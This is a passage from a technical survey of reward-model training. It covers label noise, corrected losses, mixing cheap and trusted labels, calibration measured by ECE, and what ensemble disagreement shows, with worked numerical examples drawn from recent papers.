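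The result can reverse when clean labels strongly favour one response. Suppose they favour A in 90% of pairs that look alike to the model. With 16% noise, most of the labels favouring B are mistakes, and a single label carries only 24% of a clean label's information. A label that two annotators agree on carries 70%, which is nearly three times as much, and takes 2.7 times as many judgements to obtain. But if annotators were right 95% of the time, single labels would give more information per judgement here too. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reports a similar threshold for crowdsourced classification. It finds that when examples are cheap and annotations expensive, labelling many examples once is better if the workers are good enough.

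New pairs also cost money, because the team may have to write prompts, generate outputs or find customers' real questions. If a new pair costs more than about half as much as a judgement, having an expert settle disagreements provides more information for the money than single labels do. Dropping disagreements wastes pairs, so it beats single labels only if a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a judgement. If the team has just 5,000 real questions about maritime insurance, it can't buy more pairs at all. Single labels on those questions are worth 2,300 clean labels, and expert-settled labels are worth 4,200.

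Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, suggest a different way to save labelling effort, by discarding close pairs. They calculate that when between 30% and 70% of people prefer one response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgements per pair, depending on the confidence required. So they train an initial reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, then remove the pairs whose responses it scores most similarly. They report that the improvement from removing these pairs can outweigh the loss of data.

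Part of their evidence is weak, because the "calibrated accuracy" they report is the probability the model assigns to the preferred output, and wider score gaps can raise it without changing which output the model chooses. The formula also gives some reason to keep close pairs, since a clean label gives more information about the score difference when the pair is evenly matched than when it is lopsided. But annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs. At a noise rate of 40%, a label carries only 4% of a clean label's information, so discarding it loses little.

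### Why accuracy survives random flips

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of random label noise by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in a share of the training pairs. They used the same four datasets and range of model sizes as in their experiments on data quantity. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. On UltraFeedback and the LMSYS votes, every model kept at least 92%. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, but a chat-tuned version of that model kept 93% on the same data, so chance in one training run may account for some of the drop.

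Percentages of peak accuracy again make the models look better than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If peak accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 79% of it has kept only about a quarter of its improvement over guessing.

Still, the models did well considering how much information the flips destroy. Random flips usually weaken a preference without reversing it. If clean labels favour A 90% of the time, flipping 30% of them leaves 66% in favour of A. A reward model with enough similar pairs will still rank A higher, only with less confidence. Shen and colleagues found just this: as they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5. (The effect on calibration error is a separate matter.)

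Flat learning curves help explain why wrong labels lower accuracy so little. Flipping 30% of labels leaves at most $(1-2\times0.3)^2$, or 16%, of the information, which is like cutting 100,000 labels to 16,000, a loss of about 2.6 doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, the gain OpenAI measured on summaries, accuracy would fall from 75% to about 72%, or 96% of its peak. On SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points, the same calculation from a peak of 80% predicts that models would keep 84% to 92% of their peak accuracy. They kept 85% to 94%.

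The flipping results show that accuracy changes slowly with the amount of information in the labels, whether it comes from better labels or more of them. They don't show that quality matters less than quantity. Replacing labels that are 84% right with the same number that are 96.5% right multiplies the information by 1.9. That is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of labels, which adds about one percentage point of accuracy on OpenAI's curve.

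Other experiments also show a gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded preferences, a model scored 80.4% on RewardBench after the researchers replaced a quarter of its labels with random ones, and 75.7% after they replaced half. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, close to chance. Safety scores fell least, while scores for reasoning and difficult chat fell more. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard Bradley-Terry model's best RewardBench score fell steadily as the researchers flipped more labels, and reached chance when they had flipped half.

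Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from a Bradley-Terry model instead of flipping them at a fixed rate, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels changed as a result. The best achievable reward followed much the same curve as before. Their theory predicts that the pattern will appear only with more comparisons, which fits the idea that random noise makes a dataset effectively smaller.

An ensemble offers little extra protection against this noise if every member trains on the same flipped labels.

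### Correcting the loss for noise

If a team knows the noise rate, it can change the training loss instead of the labels. Let $L_{\text{obs}}$ be the usual loss for the recorded label and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss for the opposite label. One common method, the conservative loss, trains on

$$(1-e)\,L_{\text{obs}}+e\,L_{\text{rev}}.$$

This limits how confident the model becomes. At $e=0.16$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the recorded winner's score exceeds the loser's by log(0.84/0.16), or 1.66, so training does not push the gap any wider.

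Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, meaning that its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. They subtract where the conservative loss adds:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{obs}}-e\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2e}.$$

For the two lease summaries, the ordinary loss is 0.37 if the label favours A and 1.17 if it favours B. With a noise rate of 16%, the corrected losses are 0.18 and 1.36. If A is the clean choice, the recorded label favours A 84% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.16 × 1.36, or 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss with the clean label.

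In experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, language models trained with the correction withstood label noise better than models trained with the ordinary or conservative loss. The researchers say the method extends to reward models. One danger is that the corrected loss has no lower limit, so a network that can memorise a pair can keep reducing the loss by widening the score gap, even if the label is wrong. Training would therefore need to stop early or penalise large scores.

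Both losses need an estimate of $e$, but the symmetric losses studied in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) do not. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the opposite label always add up to the same constant. Random flips then rescale the average loss and add a constant, but the same scores still minimise it. An example is $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. However, the scores no longer give meaningful probabilities. If 60% of people prefer A, this loss keeps falling as A's lead in score grows, just as it would if everyone preferred A.

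None of these corrections restores the information that the noise destroyed. They also assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Suppose 10% of a team's labels are wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 90% of labels are right for every kind of pair, and a good enough reward model could learn the right preference everywhere. Now suppose all the mistakes fall on the 15% of pairs in which the worse answer is confident and false. Two thirds of the labels on those pairs are wrong, so the model will learn to prefer the false answers. Its accuracy can't exceed 85% no matter how many such labels the team adds.

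Keeping only the labels on which two annotators agree can raise the error rate. If each annotator is wrong on 55% of a certain kind of pair, and their mistakes are independent, the labels they agree on are wrong 60% of the time. For such pairs, the team needs evidence that the annotators didn't have, such as a web search, a test run of the code or an expert's opinion.

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes of this sort in labels from reward models. They found that several popular reward models gave undeservedly high scores to answers from certain language models. To measure the effect, they generated answers to 20,000 prompts with GPT-4o-mini and with one of the overrated models, a version of Google's Gemma. They had each of five reward models label the pairs, then trained it further on its own labels. This changed each reward model's average score on RM-Bench, a test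 of sensitivity to content and style, by half a point or less.

The researchers then corrected the labels using the two language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. The ratings imply how often Gemma's answers should win. For each reward model, the researchers added a constant to Gemma's scores so that Gemma's predicted win rate matched this figure, then relabelled the pairs with the adjusted scores. Training on the corrected labels raised the average RM-Bench score by 0.74 points over the original models. The most biased reward model gained 1.6 points overall and 5.2 on chat, while the least biased lost 0.3.

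This correction needed no new human judgements on the 20,000 pairs. The comparison makes uncorrected labels look especially poor, because a model learns little new from training on its own labels. But it shows how a small amount of outside evidence can be useful if it measures an error that affects the whole dataset.

### Skywork's eight rounds

The largest experiment on curated preference labels comes from Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2 from more than 40 public sources. Starting with about 80,000 existing pairs, they ran eight rounds of labelling by people and language models:

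1. They train a reward model on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and test it on "gold" labels, which people have verified.
2. For each gold pair, they look for similar unlabelled pairs. If the reward model chose the wrong output, they retrieve up to eight. If it chose correctly with probability $p$, they retrieve $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A correct choice at 0.55 therefore brings in four new pairs, and one at 0.9 brings in one.
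3. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompts include similar gold pairs as examples, each model judges a pair more than once, and the team combines the results.
4. The new human labels join the gold set and the new machine labels join the silver set, ready for the next round.

The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The team then applied its automatic filters to tens of millions more and kept 26 million in total. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels, which is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. The human labels were useful mainly as test cases and examples, because each one could then affect hundreds of machine labels.

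In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, the researchers compared curated and uncurated data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial training set did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the benchmark average, with the largest gains in the final, automatic stage. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. In the final version, the researchers also added discarded pairs to the training set with their labels reversed, which raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

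They also compared labelling methods within a single round. Curation by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. Including similar gold pairs in the models' prompts added about 0.9 points. In the experiment on human labels described earlier, the gain ranged from 0.4 points without guidance or tools to 3.2 under the full protocol.

### Why verification helped so much

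Random label noise can't easily explain Skywork's results, which seem to contradict the flipping experiments. In those experiments, far worse labels barely hurt the models. If 35% of Skywork's uncurated labels were wrong at random (roughly the share of all pairs that the pipeline later discarded), each label would still carry up to 9% of a clean label's information. The 12 million labels would then be worth up to about a million clean ones, which should have been a large addition to a set of 80,000.

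The gain from the full protocol also seems too large to come only from removing random errors. Even if verification raised label accuracy from 84% to 100%, it would provide only 2.2 times the information, equivalent to slightly more than doubling the number of labels. On OpenAI's summary curve, that would add about 1.2 points, whereas the full protocol beat unaided human curation by 2.8. The tests were different, so the comparison is loose, but the searches and other tools probably also corrected mistakes that annotators tended to share, such as preferring a plausible but false answer.

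Agreement with the gold labels supports the same conclusion. People without language models matched 81% of the gold labels on objective questions, compared with 75% for language models alone. The combined method, with similar gold pairs as examples, matched 93%. Using more machine labels didn't help, which suggests that many of them repeat the same mistakes. If all the mistakes were random, the team could cheaply make up for the language models' lower accuracy by labelling three times as many pairs.

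Curation may have helped for reasons other than label accuracy. It also changes which pairs remain, and the annotators gave priority to objective questions with little controversy, which are common in the benchmarks. The uncurated pairs may also have added little because they covered the wrong subjects, as in Shen and colleagues' tests of data quantity. The comparison of labelling methods covers only one round, because each round builds on the last and labelling takes too long to repeat the pipeline for every method. The comparison supports verification, but a team shouldn't expect its own labels to add 3.2 points.

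### Mixing cheap and trusted labels

A team can mix different kinds of label. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested mixtures on two-way classification tasks, such as choosing whether an answer to a science question is right. They priced correct labels at $1 and labels from a small language model at $0.10. They trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

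| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, the best mixture contains about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, with the money split almost evenly between them. The model learns the task from the cheap labels, and training on the correct ones then fixes some of what it learned wrongly. The researchers gained another two points at the same budget by buying correct labels for the examples on which the partly trained model was least certain.

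The small model's cheap labels lose their advantage at larger budgets, probably because the small model keeps making the same kinds of mistake, and with more labels the larger model mostly learns to copy those mistakes. If the mistakes were random, the cheap labels should work better than correct ones at every budget, because ten cheap labels cost as much as one correct label and would carry more information as long as the small model was right more than about 66% of the time. Some datasets also ran out of examples at the highest budgets, which put the cheap labels at a disadvantage.

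The number of labels needed won't transfer to preference labels, because it changed considerably with model size alone. On a general knowledge test, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the mixture of trusted and cheap labels during training. It gets both kinds of label for each pair in a small set, and only cheap labels for a large pool. At each step, it calculates how the small set would change the model under each kind of label. The average difference between the two changes estimates the cheap labeller's bias, $B$.

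Earlier methods, such as one called PP-SSL, use this difference to remove the bias completely. That leaves a random error whose variance can't fall below $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of trusted labels in the step and $S$ is the part of their variance that the cheap labels can't account for. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random error. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight on the trusted correction is

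$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

If $B$ is 0.1, $S$ is 1 and $n$ is 50, the weight is one third, and the mean squared error is a third of the best unbiased method's. With 1,000 trusted labels, the weight rises to 0.91 and the advantage almost disappears. The method therefore helps most when trusted labels are few and the cheap labeller is only mildly biased.

The researchers tested this on reward models, training only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. They treated 5% of an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset as trusted, and other reward models labelled the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

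| Cheap labeller's agreement with held-out labels | Trusted labels only | Simple pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With simple pooling, adding the cheap labeller's labels improved the reward model when they agreed with the held-out labels 74% of the time. At 66% agreement, adding them made the model slightly worse than training on about 4,000 trusted labels alone.

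The size of ABC-Align's advantage is harder to believe. In the last row, a scoring layer with random weights produced the cheap labels, so they should carry no information about which output is better, yet accuracy rose by five points. The method also did better with the 74% labeller than with the 82% one. Chance or differences in training may account for several points of the gain. In another experiment, the method reached 77% with 1% of pairs trusted and 20% of the cheap labels randomly flipped. But in a test of fixed mixtures, it reached only about 68% with five times as many trusted labels and half the flips.

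### Dividing the budget

A team with a budget of 20,000 judgements could begin with its test set, because adding test pairs doesn't remove mistakes that annotators and models share. Labelling 3,000 pairs twice and having an expert settle disagreements takes about 6,800 judgements. The team could then use 1,000 for an audit in which experts recheck 100 training labels in each of ten categories, using searches and tests where they apply. If 16 of the 100 labels in a category are wrong, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the audit can easily distinguish a category with ordinary carelessness from one in which most labels are wrong.

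The audit also has to check whether the mistakes share a pattern. If experts find 16 unrelated mistakes among casual chats, the team can buy more single labels there. But if the 16 mistakes in the medical category all favour a confident answer over a correct one, more of the same labels would reinforce the error, so the team should buy fact-checked labels for that kind of pair instead.

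## Calibration and what ensemble disagreement shows

A team can use an ensemble's average prediction as the chance that people prefer output A to output B, and disagreement among the members as a warning that this average may be wrong. The evidence for the first use is much better than for the second. More labels tend to improve the average prediction, while cleaner labels can raise or lower the measured calibration error, depending on the test.

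### Measuring calibration

To calculate ECE, the team sorts its predictions into $M$ groups, often ten, by predicted probability. In each group it compares the average prediction with the observed rate:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed rate}_m-\text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ the total. Suppose an ensemble gives its choice a probability of 95% on 500 test pairs and is right on 85% of them. On another 500 pairs it gives 65% and is right on 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, each with a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.05.

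The calculation can go wrong because preference datasets usually list the winning output first. If the team compares the predicted probability that the first output wins with how often it did, the observed rate is 100% in every group. In the example, this would give an ECE of 0.32. Shen and colleagues point out that only a model that is always certain and always right could then have an ECE of zero.

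They fix this by counting each pair twice, once in each order, with the outcome reversed to match. The example then has four groups of 500, with predictions of 95%, 65%, 35% and 5% and observed rates of 85%, 65%, 35% and 15%. The ECE is again 0.05. Using only the probability of the model's preferred output gives the same ECE, but counting both orders shows the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. *RewardUQ* also counts both orders.

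A model can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. If it gives every pair 50%, its ECE is exactly zero when the team counts both orders. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. This model's Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the ensemble in the example. Chance also affects ECE. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over the ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would have an ECE of about 0.02.

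Wrong test labels can make an ensemble look overconfident. If 11% of test labels are wrong at random, and people really do prefer the ensemble's choice 95% of the time, that choice will match the labels only 85% of the time (0.11 + 0.78 × 0.95). Label errors could therefore explain the whole gap in the first group. If they do, the ensemble should also match the labels on only 62% of the second group, so comparing the groups can help the team judge whether label errors are the cause.

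### Why worse labels can give a better ECE

Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the training labels lowered ECE from 0.183 to 0.086 in a single model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The experiment varied label quality, not quantity. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a team could improve calibration by deliberately mislabeling some of its training data.

The likely explanation is that the original model was overconfident and the flips lowered its confidence. Flipping 30% of labels turns a clean preference of 95% into 68%, and one of 65% into 56%. Suppose a model trained on clean labels is 95% confident in its choices on a benchmark but right on only 77%, a gap of 18 points. After the flips, it is 68% confident and right on 76%, so the gap shrinks to 8 points and the model is now underconfident. It has learned nothing new about which outputs are better.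 If half the labels were flipped, the model would be guessing, but its ECE would be near zero because its predictions would all be near 50%.

The same effect may reveal noise already in the data. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, predictions moved more quickly toward 50% in models trained on HH-RLHF and the LMSYS votes than in models trained on the other two datasets. They suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

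Verification has the opposite effect, so it can raise ECE. If clean labels favour A 95% of the time on a set of pairs, an ensemble that learns the label frequencies well will predict 81% when 16% of its training labels are wrong, and 91% when only 4% are. On the team's own verified test pairs, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 14 points to 4. But if the same ensemble is right on only 80% of an unfamiliar benchmark's pairs, the gap there grows from 1 point to 11. A team that tested only on the benchmark might conclude that verification had damaged the ensemble's calibration, when the cleaner labels had only removed the underconfidence that masked its lower accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

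### When verification removes disagreement

Verification can also cause overconfidence on the team's own pairs, if the team keeps only the labels on which two annotators agree. This is the filter that turned a 70% preference into 84% in the earlier example. In general, if a share $p$ of people prefer A, the share of surviving labels for A is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

If $p=\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the score difference that fits people's preferences, this equals $\sigma(2d)$. A reward model trained on the filtered labels therefore learns to double every score difference.

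| People who prefer A | Labels for A after the filter | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 95% | 99.7% | 5 points |

Storing the majority of three votes as a single label has a milder effect, turning 70% into 78%.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. It assumes the training set contains many similar pairs, so that the model can learn how often A wins. On questions of taste, a test set filtered in the same way will not show the overconfidence, so the team should keep contested pairs in its test set, along with each annotator's first vote.

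### Good averages and uninformative disagreement

Gleave and Irving's 2022 paper is still the closest direct study of uncertainty in a reward model ensemble. They used OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, about 93,000 for training and 51,000 for testing. They also used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as unfamiliar test data. Their language models had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

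Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuning updated the whole network. To make the members differ more, the researchers gave each training comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability. Each member therefore trained on about half the comparisons and shared about half of those with any other member.

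The researchers plotted how often the models were right against their stated confidence, and most of the curves lay close to the ideal line. Calibration improved with more labels and with larger models. The researchers give no ECE values for these curves, so a team can't use them to estimate how much another 10,000 labels would help. The labels were ordinary human judgements, and the researchers didn't compare verified labels with unverified ones.

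Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could help choose which comparisons to label. Their system drew 16 comparisons at a time and requested a label for one, up to a total of 4,096. It chose the comparison at random, by lowest confidence, by greatest disagreement, or by a form of Thompson sampling. Over five seeds, no other rule led to significantly higher accuracy than random choice on any of the three test sets. The researchers suggest that choosing by low confidence didn't help because aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between comparisons and often exceeded epistemic uncertainty. That doesn't explain why disagreement, which is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did no better.

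To find out why, they needed to know the ensemble's error on each comparison, which human labels can't provide. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. Then they trained ensembles on some of these labels. For each test comparison, they calculated the variance of the members' probabilities and the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability.

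The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. If both followed a bell curve, then for two comparisons picked at random, the one with more variance would have the larger error 58% of the time with 3 members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did slightly better, and the benefit of giving each member different data was too small to distinguish from chance.

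An ensemble's average prediction can be well calibrated even when disagreement among its members is almost useless for detecting errors. Suppose every member gives A an 80% chance of winning on two equally common kinds of pair, but people choose A 95% of the time on the first kind and 65% on the second. People then choose A 80% of the time overall, which matches the prediction, so the ECE is zero. Each prediction is still off by 15 percentage points, and disagreement can't reveal this because the members all give the same prediction.

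Gleave and Irving's explanation, shared pretraining, implies a trade-off. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also leaves the members alike. They propose training several language models from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately, which supports the proposal but doesn't show that disagreement becomes more informative. Gleave and Irving also extrapolate from their curve to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. Their study covers only summaries, and they note that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on such a narrow task.

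### Starting weights matter more than the method

*RewardUQ* compares more recent approaches on several datasets. It includes an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and two methods that get uncertainty from one model. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off, and a Bayesian linear head calculates uncertainty with a formula.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting weights had the largest effects, and the researchers conclude that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward prediction. For a team whose ensemble uses heads on a frozen general model, changing the starting model is probably a better first step than changing how the ensemble estimates uncertainty.

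All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 in the two cases that *RewardUQ* shows in detail. The results are similar partly because the researchers preferred settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. Gains in the paper's ranking score shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Gleave and Irving had found that calibration improved with size, but their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in *RewardUQ*.

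The ranking score depends on the definition of a confident prediction. *RewardUQ* gives each output a range around its average score and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of the two outputs being compared don't overlap. Suppose one member scores outputs A and B 0.8 and 0.0, and another scores them 1.6 and 0.8. Both members score A 0.8 higher than B, but the ranges overlap because of the free constant, so the prediction counts as unconfident. A team that cares about pairs can avoid this by measuring the spread of the score differences.

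In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found ensemble disagreement somewhat more useful, though they studied ratings of single outputs rather than preferences between pairs, and varied the uncertainty method rather than the labels. On HelpSteer, an ensemble explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings for the half of the test outputs on which it was least uncertain, while an ordinary model explained 35.7% for a random half.

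On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's mean squared error was 0.47 on the half of the outputs it selected, and the ordinary model's was 1.48 on a random half. The share of variation explained rose only from 56% to 63% with the ensemble. These figures imply that the ratings in the ensemble's half varied only about 38% as much as those in the random half. So the ensemble mostly selected outputs with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. A single model that predicted a range of ratings, and used held-out labels to adjust the width of that range, did better than the ensemble on all three datasets.

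### Recalibrating with verified labels

A team can often reduce overconfidence without retraining anything. Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying the sigmoid:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{T}\right).$$

The team chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out labels. A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 50% and one below 1 moves them away from it, without changing accuracy. If a team trained only on pairs with two matching votes, and its ensemble learned those labels perfectly, the score differences would double, and a temperature of 2 would exactly undo this.

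A single temperature can't correct every error. For the ensemble with predictions of 95% and 65%, the best value is about 1.6. It lowers the 95% prediction to 86%, close to the observed 85%, but it also lowers the 65% prediction, which was already right, to 60%. The ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.033.

Fitting the temperature takes few labels compared with training. In this example, 100 held-out pairs would usually give a value between 1.1 and 2.8, and 1,000 pairs would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 1.9. The validation set of 1,000 verified labels described earlier would be enough. Fitting on unverified labels would make the ensemble underconfident, because errors in the labels would look like model overconfidence.

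The team should combine the ensemble members before fitting the temperature. Suppose four members give score differences of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Averaging the differences gives a probability of 73%, while averaging the four probabilities gives 69%, so the two averages need different temperatures. With either average, fitting a temperature does not make disagreement a better guide to error, because dividing every member's scores by the same number shrinks all the spreads by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

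In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested recalibration on a single AI judge built by their company, FuturixAI, and on an existing reward model. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not which of two answers people preferred. The researchers fitted one number that scales the log-odds and another that shifts them. For preference pairs, the shift should be zero, because swapping the outputs must turn a 70% probability that the first is better into 30%. The shift is necessary for single answers because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point.

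Putting the reward model's raw scores for single answers through the sigmoid gave an average predicted probability of 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.455. Recalibrating with 100 labels reduced the ECE to 0.073 but did not make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer would still outscore a wrong one only about 71% of the time.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also used their judge to train a small language model on maths problems. They fitted the two numbers beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and kept them fixed during training. On 25,600 new answers, the judge's ECE was 0.074. The same underlying model without the judge's special training had an ECE of 0.141 after an equivalent fit.

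The calibration did not hold on hard problems, where the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct but only 17% were. Much of this gap could come from the lower share of correct answers, which was about 36% in the data used to fit the two calibration parameters. If that share falls to 17% and nothing else changes, an answer that warranted a 50% probability would now warrant about 27%. The researchers suggest refitting on 100 labelled hard answers but had not yet tried this. On programming questions, refitting on 100 labelled answers from that subject reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

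This suggests fitting a separate temperature for each kind of prompt that has enough labels. For example, a few hundred verified labels on maritime insurance might barely change overall accuracy, but show that the predictions the ensemble makes with 90% confidence on insurance questions are right only 70% of the time.

Grades of preference are hard to recover from a reward model's scores after training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compares a single model trained on graded preferences with standard models whose scores the researchers converted into grades afterwards. On 448 test pairs, the graded model was within one grade of the human answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best standard model. Both approaches had access to the grades, so the difference came from how they used them. The graded model also made 282 wrong choices on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary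 Bradley-Terry model. Its average score gap on those mistakes was 0.5, compared with 3.8, but the two models' scores may be on different scales, so the gaps may not be directly comparable.

### Making the members vote like people

In all of these methods, disagreement between members is meant to indicate the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it to represent disagreement among people. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of members that score output A above output B matches the share of annotators who prefer A.

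The researchers measure the average squared gap between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the share of ensemble votes it receives. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single model that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. With three equally weighted members, two of which vote for A, the error falls to about 0.001. The researchers prove that the number of members needed grows only in proportion to one over the allowed error. For example, if each member copied a randomly chosen annotator, 25 members would be enough for an average squared error of at most 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points or less.

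In practice, they train the members one after another. The first learns the annotators' vote shares, each later one learns the remaining gap, and the system then adjusts all the weights. On four datasets with several judgements per pair, ensembles of two to four members had lower errors than any single model could achieve by casting one fixed vote per pair. Improvement slowed at about six members. The experiment varied the number of members, not the number or quality of labels. One dataset used judgements from models instead of people.

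The comparison omits a single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Such a model can predict that 70% of people will prefer A without combining votes from several models, so it may be enough for a team that only needs accurate probabilities. The ensemble is more useful if the team wants separate reward models that represent different tastes, for example to train language models with different styles.

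This approach needs the original votes. A team that stores only the majority choice, or drops contested pairs during verification, loses the vote splits that the members are supposed to learn. Testing the result well also requires several votes per pair. With four annotators and a true split of 70–30, sampling error adds about 0.05 to the measured squared error, even for a perfect ensemble.

### What should happen as labels grow

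More labels should make the members of an ordinary ensemble agree more, at least on pairs like those in the training data. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* makes the expected pattern explicit. If $z$ is an output's embedding, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser in a training pair, the uncertainty about the output's score is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_{\text{pairs}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I,$$

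where λ sets how uncertain the model is before it has any labels. Four times as many labels of the same kind make $H$ about four times as large and halve the uncertainty. Labels on casual chat add almost nothing to $H$ in directions that matter only for insurance questions, so uncertainty there should stay high.

Swapping the winner and loser in a pair doesn't change $H$. A wrong label therefore reduces the stated uncertainty as much as a correct one, and verifying 5,000 labels would leave $H$ unchanged. Ensembles do respond to wrong labels, because members trained on different samples are exposed to different errors. But label noise also shrinks score differences. On pairs where clean labels favour A 95% of the time, the score difference that fits the labels is 2.9 without noise and 1.4 with 16% noise. After verification, the spread of raw scores across members could rise simply because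 score differences are larger overall.

Disagreement can also fall much faster than error. Suppose each member's predicted probabilities have an individual error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, and a shared error of 10 percentage points that comes from the annotators' habits and doesn't shrink. Quadrupling the number of labels would then halve the disagreement but leave the shared error at 10 points.

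| Labels | Individual error, visible as disagreement | Shared error | Typical total error of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.0 points | 10 points | 14.1 points |
| 10,000 | 7.1 points | 10 points | 12.2 points |
| 20,000 | 5.0 points | 10 points | 11.2 points |
| 40,000 | 3.5 points | 10 points | 10.6 points |

Disagreement falls by 65%, but total error falls by only 25%. By the last round, disagreement is a third of the real error. Labels that corrected the annotators' habits would reduce the third column, but the members' disagreement would not show the improvement. In a pairwise calibrated ensemble, by contrast, disagreement should settle at the level of disagreement among people as the number of labels grows, rather than disappear.

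The published measurements don't test this pattern. Gleave and Irving show how calibration changes with the number of labels, but they compare disagreement with error only across different ensemble sizes and model sizes. The three training sets in *RewardUQ* range from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, but they come from different sources, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

In each retraining round, a team can record the average disagreement on the same verified test pairs and check whether the ensemble is less accurate where its members disagree more. The team should compare pairs with similar average predictions, because close pairs tend to show more disagreement in probabilities, as the sigmoid is steepest at 50%, and any model is also most often wrong on them. If the ensemble predicts about 75% on two groups of 600 pairs, and is right on 80% of those with little disagreement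 but only 70% of those with a lot, then disagreement adds information that the average lacks. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance.

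## Flagging low-quality and harmful outputs

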